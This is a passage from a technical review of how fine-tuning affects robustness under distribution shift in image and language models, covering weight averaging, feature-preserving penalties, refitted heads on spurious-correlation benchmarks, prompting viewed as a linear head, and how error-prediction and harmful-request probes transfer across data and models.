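Averaging with the fully fine-tuned model raised accuracy by 8.3 points under shift and slightly on ImageNet. In the table, training a new head on unchanged features lowered accuracy under shift by 0.8 points, and training the backbone as well lowered it by another 4.0. Most of the loss therefore appeared only when the features could change.

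When two models differ only in their heads, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their scores. Wortsman and colleagues measured each head's confidence by the gap between its two highest scores, and found that the fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet while the zero-shot head was more confident under shift. The averaged prediction therefore tends to match that of the head better suited to the image.

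The reason averaging works is less obvious for whole networks, because their outputs don't depend linearly on their weights. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights typically gives a classifier no better than guessing. But when one network was fine-tuned from the other, accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues connect this to earlier findings about networks that share part of their training, but they don't explain why accuracy along the line changes differently on familiar and shifted data.

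Averaging also makes the result depend less on training settings, which are hard to choose from ImageNet accuracy alone. Without averaging, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging removed the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy at the higher learning rate.

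The method normally needs a pretrained model that can already do the task. For networks without a zero-shot head, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a linear probe as one end of the line and a network that was probed and then fine-tuned as the other. Some networks also store running averages of their features for normalisation. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that when an object detector lost the ability to recognise things outside its fine-tuning data, restoring these averages accounted for more of the recovery on one dataset than restoring the weights.

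Weight averaging still compares well with newer methods. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), it scored 66.6% on average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 60.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 64.7% for FLYP, which fine-tunes CLIP with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. On ImageNet-A, however, it still fell short of the zero-shot model, scoring 47.6% against 50.1%. Averaging may add little to a method that already protects the features. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it raised the accuracy of the paper's own method under shift from 63.2% to only 63.5%.

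### Staying close to the pretrained model during training

Other methods add a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the pretrained model. L2-SP penalises changes in the weights, and LDIFS penalises changes in the features of the training images. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that both measure the wrong thing, because a small change in weights or features can have a large effect on predictions for unfamiliar inputs. They penalise changes in the predictions themselves. Since they have no shifted images to compare predictions on, they substitute randomly altered copies of the training images. Their method, FRR-FT, minimises

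classification loss + λ₁ · mean |f(x′) − f₀(x′)|² + λ₂ · mean KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)),

where f is the network in training, f₀ is the original CLIP and x′ is an altered copy of the image x. The second term keeps predictions on altered images close to the original ones. KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, so the third term makes the network treat an image and its altered copy alike. The table compares the methods on ImageNet and its variants.

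| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 59.4% | 59.8% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 41.6% |
| L2-SP (weights) | 75.5% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| LDIFS (features) | 81.4% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 41.7% |
| FRR-FT (predictions) | 83.3% | 63.0% | 76.9% | 46.3% |

Three of the penalties do better than zero-shot CLIP under shift on the vision transformer, but only FRR-FT does on the ResNet-50. This supports the claim that the effectiveness of the older penalties depends on the architecture.

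Part of the gain may come from training on altered images. On a smaller transformer, the third term alone raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and shifted accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%. Adding the second term raised shifted accuracy to 52.2%, above the zero-shot model's 49.8%, so staying close to the original predictions also helped. The comparison leaves out weight averaging. *The Geometry of Robustness* reports that weight averaging reaches 82.5% on ImageNet and about 62% over four of the variants, apparently with the same vision transformer. FRR-FT's lead over this much simpler method may therefore be only about a point.

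All these scores are for whole classifiers, so they don't show whether the features got worse. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one of ten datasets, then fitted new linear heads on the other datasets. They compared the accuracy of these heads with that of heads fitted on the original features. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the other datasets fell by 4.4 points on average, and by 11.1 points when the fine-tuning data were SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Because each dataset got a new head, the loss must come from the features. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced the average loss only to 2.6 points.

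Their own method is meant to preserve which images resemble one another. For each image in a training batch, it finds the nearest neighbours in the original feature space. The loss pulls these images together in the new feature space and pushes the others away, whatever their labels. A small extra network generates artificial features, or "proxies", to make the batch more varied. With this method, accuracy on the other datasets rose by 1.5 points on average, while accuracy on the fine-tuning data stayed almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (91.8% against 91.9%). Without the proxies, the gain was still 1.4 points, and the method added 7% to training time instead of 17%.

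Huang and colleagues tested models on different tasks from the one used for fine-tuning, such as recognising textures after fine-tuning on cars. Fine-tuning could remove features that a car classifier no longer needs without making it worse at recognising cars in a new city, so their figures don't measure how much accuracy the same task would lose under shift. They also found that how far features move is an imperfect guide to the harm. On one dataset, their method moved the features further than LDIFS did but preserved more accuracy on other tasks. The distances that Kumar and colleagues measured on Living-17 may therefore be an imperfect guide too.

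### Robustness that fades during training

A network trained from random weights may also lose good features. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on ImageNet classes and compared the features of clean pictures with those of corrupted copies. In the shallow layers, those nearest the pixels, the features were most similar early in training and then gradually became less similar. Similarity did not decline this way in the deeper layers.

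Two methods are designed to preserve the early state of the shallow layers. Early-Phase Stabilization (EPS) stops updating these layers after the first part of training. Asymmetric Weight Reversion (AWR) trains them for longer, resets them to an earlier saved copy, and then continues training them with a much smaller learning rate. In both methods, the deeper layers train normally throughout. On the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's accuracy improved from 39.2% to 42.5% with EPS and 43.1% with AWR.

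The gain often comes with lower accuracy on clean images. When Yang and colleagues combined the methods with common training techniques such as CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, clean ImageNet accuracy usually fell by about 2 points.

The claim that robustness "emerges" during early training is also open to doubt. Yang and colleagues varied when EPS freezes the shallow layers, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness was, if anything, slightly better with earlier freezing. At epoch 0, those layers still have their random starting weights. The benefit may therefore come from preventing the shallow layers from fitting fine details of clean images, whether or not they have learned something robust first.

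The finding fits the earlier evidence that the first layers matter most for corruptions. Yang and colleagues limit their explanation to such low-level changes, so it may not apply to new backgrounds or drawings. They also trained from scratch, so their results don't show whether the shallow layers of a pretrained network fade in the same way during fine-tuning.

### When full fine-tuning is the better choice

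Freezing the backbone helps only if its features are already good. Fine-tuning did better than freezing on Living-17 with the weaker MoCo-v1 backbone, and on DomainBed the heads that Rosenfeld and colleagues refitted were reliable only on fine-tuned features. When the new data closely resemble the training data, as on CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning's distortion of the features matters little and its gain in in-distribution accuracy carries over.

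A task can also need features that pretraining didn't supply, as in the physical simulations of *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*. In that paper, full fine-tuning outperformed training small modules on a frozen backbone. Its advantage grew with the size of the shift under one way of allocating the target data and shrank under another, so a larger shift isn't always a reason to retrain the whole model.

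The wildlife photographs in iWildCam are a more familiar case. Yuan and colleagues' smaller CLIP transformer correctly classified 12.9% of images from new cameras before fine-tuning and 60.2% afterwards. The model clearly needed training on the task, but this comparison doesn't show that its backbone had to change. The main problem may have been the zero-shot head, as it was for CLIP on handwritten digits. Testing this would require a linear probe. FRR-FT reached 72.5%, so limiting the changes helped even here. That gain probably didn't come from preserving the original predictions, since most of them were wrong. Keeping predictions consistent when images are altered is a more plausible reason.

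A linear probe that does poorly on familiar data can still beat full fine-tuning under shift. On the FMoW satellite images, Kumar and colleagues' linear probe scored 49.1% in North America, 7.4 points less than full fine-tuning, which suggests that the pretrained features fitted the task badly. In Africa and Europe the linear probe was still 4.6 points ahead, although the fine-tuned networks' results varied a lot between runs.

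## Whether the pattern holds in language

Text classifiers can have the same two parts as image classifiers. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned from books and Wikipedia by filling in missing words. To classify comments or reviews, engineers put a linear head on its final features and fine-tune the whole network. Researchers could therefore repeat many of the image experiments on text.

### Pretrained transformers and older text models

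*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training on one kind of text and testing on another. Most of the older models started from GloVe or word2vec, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A small network, such as an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, then learned from the task's data how to combine these numbers. BERT is a *transformer*, whose features for a word depend on the words around it, and its whole backbone had already been pretrained. RoBERTa has the same architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text.

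The table shows two of the shifts. In the first, models learned to judge long film reviews written by ordinary viewers (IMDb) and then judged short ones written by critics (SST-2). In the second, they learned to rate how similar two headlines are and then rated pairs of sentences from news articles. Scores for the second task are correlations with the correct ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | IMDb reviews | Critics' reviews | Headlines | News sentences |
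|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM on GloVe | 91.3% | 79.9% | 69.9 | 25.4 |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | 91.0% | 80.0% | 69.6 | 10.9 |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 87.0 | 69.9 |
| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% | 88.3 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 91.3 | 75.5 |

The LSTM and BERT Base are half a point apart on IMDb and almost 8 points apart on the critics' reviews. This looks like effective robustness, although there are too few models to fit a reliable line. Some of the other shifts were too mild to separate the models. For example, the convolutional network dropped only 1.6 points when moved from reviews of American restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones.

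The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion. A more likely reason is that GloVe supplies only the first layer of features, while BERT's pretraining supplies every layer. But the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

BERT Large usually scored higher than BERT Base, but its accuracy didn't fall any less under shift. RoBERTa's accuracy usually fell less, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its larger and more varied pretraining data.

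### Learning from a few exceptions

These shifts changed the topic or style of the text. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) looked at shifts that break a spurious correlation. Its first task was *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, the second sentence usually follows if it repeats words from the first. The HANS test set contains pairs for which this rule fails, such as "The judge who thanked the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left".

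The second task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training set, QQP, questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing. The PAWS test set has pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Are cats smarter than dogs?" and "Are dogs smarter than cats?"

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
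| BERT Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining helped a great deal on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues explain both results by the exceptions in the training data. In 727 of MNLI's 393,000 pairs, as in the hard cases in HANS, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second doesn't follow from it. To test whether the models were learning from such pairs, Tu and colleagues took the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, removed those with the most shared words, and trained again. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

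QQP has 247 exceptions of the PAWS kind, but they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test bed, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly toward 90%. The PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex.

This qualifies Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule that pretraining can't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining alone doesn't seem to correct the bias, but a pretrained network can learn more from the few examples that contradict it. That was one possible reason ConvNext Large did well on Waterbirds with an ordinary head.

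The exceptions also take longer to learn. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when in-distribution accuracy levels off would miss part of the benefit.

Tu and colleagues also trained on several datasets at once, with a shared backbone and a separate linear head for each dataset. With the right extra datasets, accuracy on the hard examples improved and in-distribution accuracy didn't fall. The extra data could affect the main task only through the shared backbone, so this gain is evidence for better features. According to Tu and colleagues, the better features helped mainly by letting the model learn more from the exceptions.

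### Refitted heads on MultiNLI and CivilComments

The original experiments on Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits the head on group-balanced data, included two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, both with BERT. MultiNLI is MNLI with a different spurious cue, a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. Contradictions make up about a third of all training pairs but 76% of those with the cue. In CivilComments, the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims, which is more common in toxic comments than in others.

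| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, mean | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| JTT | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| SSA | 76.6% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |

On CivilComments, a new head does as well as group DRO. On MultiNLI it recovers 8.8 of the 11.8 points that group DRO gains. Group DRO may have learned better features, which would explain the remaining 3 points, or DFR may have had too few held-out examples to find the best head, since the smallest group in the validation set has only 613.

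Izmailov and colleagues separated these explanations by refitting the heads of both networks. This raised the ordinary network's accuracy on MultiNLI's worst group from 67.5% to 72.6%, while the group DRO network's accuracy barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%. The features are therefore almost equally good, and most of group DRO's advantage was in its head. Group DRO's original 73.5% is also about 4 points below the 77.7% in the table, so differences in training can change accuracy by at least as much as the 3-point shortfall.

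As on CelebA, much of the gain on CivilComments may come from correcting class imbalance, since only 11% of the training comments are toxic. Izmailov and colleagues used a simpler version of the dataset, with a single label for whether a comment mentions any of the listed groups. On this version, ordinary training scored 61.0% and a new head raised the score to 78.8%. Training the whole network with balanced classes and stopping at the best point on the validation set gave 78.9% with the original head. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already balanced, class weighting made almost no difference (68.0% against 67.5%). MultiNLI therefore provides better evidence that a new head can reduce reliance on a spurious cue in text.

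As with images, the balance of the held-out data matters. Hill and colleagues matched the amount of data and its group balance, and found a correlation above 0.9 between the worst-group accuracies of ordinary and refitted BERT networks on CivilComments.

### How much a better backbone adds

Even after refitting, BERT misclassified more than a quarter of the examples in MultiNLI's worst group. Izmailov and colleagues compared it with DeBERTa, a newer pretrained transformer. The last column shows the accuracy of a new head on a pretrained backbone that was not trained on MultiNLI. Random guessing would give about 33%.

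| Backbone | Mean | Worst group, ordinary head | Worst group, new head | Worst group, new head, untuned backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 37.4% |
| BERT Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| DeBERTa Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 58.5% |
| DeBERTa Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 61.8% |

Refitting BERT Base's head gains 7.7 points, while replacing BERT Base with DeBERTa Large gains 15.1 and requires no group labels. If we treat the refitted heads as the best available, the larger backbone lowers feature error by 11.0 points and head error by 4.1. Most of the gain here comes from features that make the relation between two sentences easier to read, whereas on Waterbirds most of the gain from a better backbone came from lower head error. DeBERTa differs from BERT in both architecture and pretraining, so these figures don't show which of the two mattered.

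Fine-tuning also matters much more on MultiNLI than on Waterbirds. A BERT Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached 45.4% with a new head, and a pretrained one without fine-tuning reached 37.4%. With both pretraining and fine-tuning, it reached 73.8%. Pretraining on Wikipedia in many languages instead of on English text lowered this only to 72.0%, so the choice of text mattered much less than pretraining at all.

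The better backbones also made the spurious cue harder to detect. A head trained to detect negation words had a worst-group accuracy of 94.9% on the network without pretraining, 83.6% on BERT Base and 68.3% on DeBERTa Large. This may be one reason DeBERTa's ordinary head made fewer errors.

### When a prompt replaces the trained head

*Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla et al., 2022) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, in-distribution accuracy alone determined accuracy under shift, and training methods designed for robustness did not significantly improve it. Models that answered from a prompt, with or without a few examples, were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones.

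Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five language tasks, and found that five robust training methods didn't significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning. When training data was plentiful, smaller fine-tuned models beat large language models in-distribution, but large models prompted with examples did better under shift. The large models they tested are now several generations old.

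These results resemble the comparison between CLIP's zero-shot head and a head fitted on ImageNet, but prompting makes the cause harder to identify. Suppose a language model receives a comment x and an instruction p to say whether x is toxic. The model computes features h(p, x) at the end of the text and gives each possible next word k the score u_k·h(p, x), where u_k is a list of weights from pretraining. Comparing the scores for "yes" and "no" is the same as using a linear head with weights u_yes − u_no.

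The user can change this head by asking for different answer words, such as "toxic" and "harmless". But rewording the instruction or adding labelled examples to the prompt also changes h, so the same frozen network computes different features for the same comment. A better prompt can therefore improve the features, how the head uses them, or both, without changing any weights. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the features at the answer also depend on that text.

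We can still separate feature error from head error for one fixed prompt by recording the features h for labelled comments and fitting a new linear head to them. If the new head classifies much better than the comparison of "yes" with "no", the prompt produced good features but the comparison used them poorly. The result applies only to that prompt, since another wording has its own feature error.

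Large language models also learn spurious cues during fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training sets in which a spurious pattern is rare (10%) or common (90%). On one instruction-following task, Llama models trained on pairs of better and worse answers averaged 40.1% with the rare pattern and 37.1% with the common one. With the common pattern, the 70-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 3-billion-parameter one when trained on these pairs (38.2% against 35.8%), but slightly worse when trained on example answers (31.4% against 33.8%). These differences are small and come from a single task, but they are not evidence that larger pretrained models are reliably less vulnerable to bias in their fine-tuning data.

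### Probes that predict a model's errors

Researchers still commonly train heads, called probes, on the internal features of language models. Some probes predict whether the model's answer is wrong. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes, usually on 1,800 examples each, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data.

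Their score measures how well a probe ranks answers. They discard the answers the probe trusts least, a few at a time, and track the average quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0. The table averages results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B over three question-answering datasets. The middle column of scores is for probes trained on nine other datasets, and the last column is for probes trained only on summaries.

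| Probe | Features from | Same dataset | Other datasets | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | Middle layer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Four-layer network | Last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| One-layer transformer | Middle layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Linear, fitted by gradient descent | Middle layer | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, fitted by exact least squares | Middle layer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

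The choice of layer hardly matters on familiar data but matters a lot on a different task. On the different task, averaging the features over all the words of the answer also worked much better than using only the last word (0.25 against 0.09). The middle layers did best in five of six language models, and later layers did best in the other, a small Qwen model. Uselis and Oh found a similar advantage for earlier layers in image networks.

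Some of the gap between layers is noise. For Llama on one dataset, the last-layer probe scored −0.33 on the different-task test in the main run but −0.02 on average over five runs. The middle-layer probe scored 0.35 in the main run and 0.29 on average, so its advantage shrinks by about half but remains clear.

The type of probe mattered much less. On a different task, a linear probe could do as well as a four-layer network, but only when Stacey and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent. This is probably because Llama has 4,096 features per layer, which gives exact least squares enough weights to fit all 1,800 examples, including chance patterns in them. Penalising large weights improved the least-squares probe from 0.05 to 0.11, and first compressing the features improved it to 0.16. The fitting method can therefore matter more than the probe's complexity.

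Most of the loss under shift looks like head error. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still did well, so the features kept information about errors. But the relation between features and errors changed from one dataset to another. Choosing a better layer seems to help because this relation changes less there.

For short answers, using the probability that the model assigned to its own answer was much simpler than training a probe and usually worked better under shift. This method scored 0.57 for Llama, while no probe-based method scored above 0.35 for Llama on data from a different task. Because it has no probe to train, it has no training data for the test data to differ from. For long answers, this probability predicted errors no better than chance. The probes did little better outside their training data, though they improved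 when another language model judged which answers were correct, replacing an automatic comparison with a reference text.

### Moving a probe to a new model

In the experiments so far, the features stayed fixed while the data or the head changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, kept the head fixed and changed the backbone. He trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four *base* models, which have only been pretrained. He then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a *distilled* model that developers had made by further training the same base. The distilled model was trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

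The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. It changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models.

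The features changed considerably. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. A probe computes w·x + b, so its output changes only when the features x change along its weights w, and part of the rotation may be in other directions. If rotation were the only cause of loss and each class formed a round normal cloud, a 30-degree turn would leave the probe cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by a probe trained on the distilled model itself.

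New prompts lowered the probes' scores far more than new models did. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, the same probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 on their own base models, a loss of 0.09 to 0.24. Moving them to the other models changed these scores by at most 0.053, usually upwards. Part of the loss may come from OR-Bench being harder, since the score of a classifier that used only the text of the prompts also fell, from 0.728 to 0.640.

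The cutoff for calling a prompt harmful carried over even less well than the ranking. A cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Choosing a new cutoff changes only the constant b, so it can't improve the ranking. Fitting new weights on OR-Bench prompts would show how much of the loss in AUC is head error, but Tsatsos tested only probes trained on XSTest. His results cover only one distillation recipe and two families of base models, so other kinds of further training could move the features in ways that affect a probe more.
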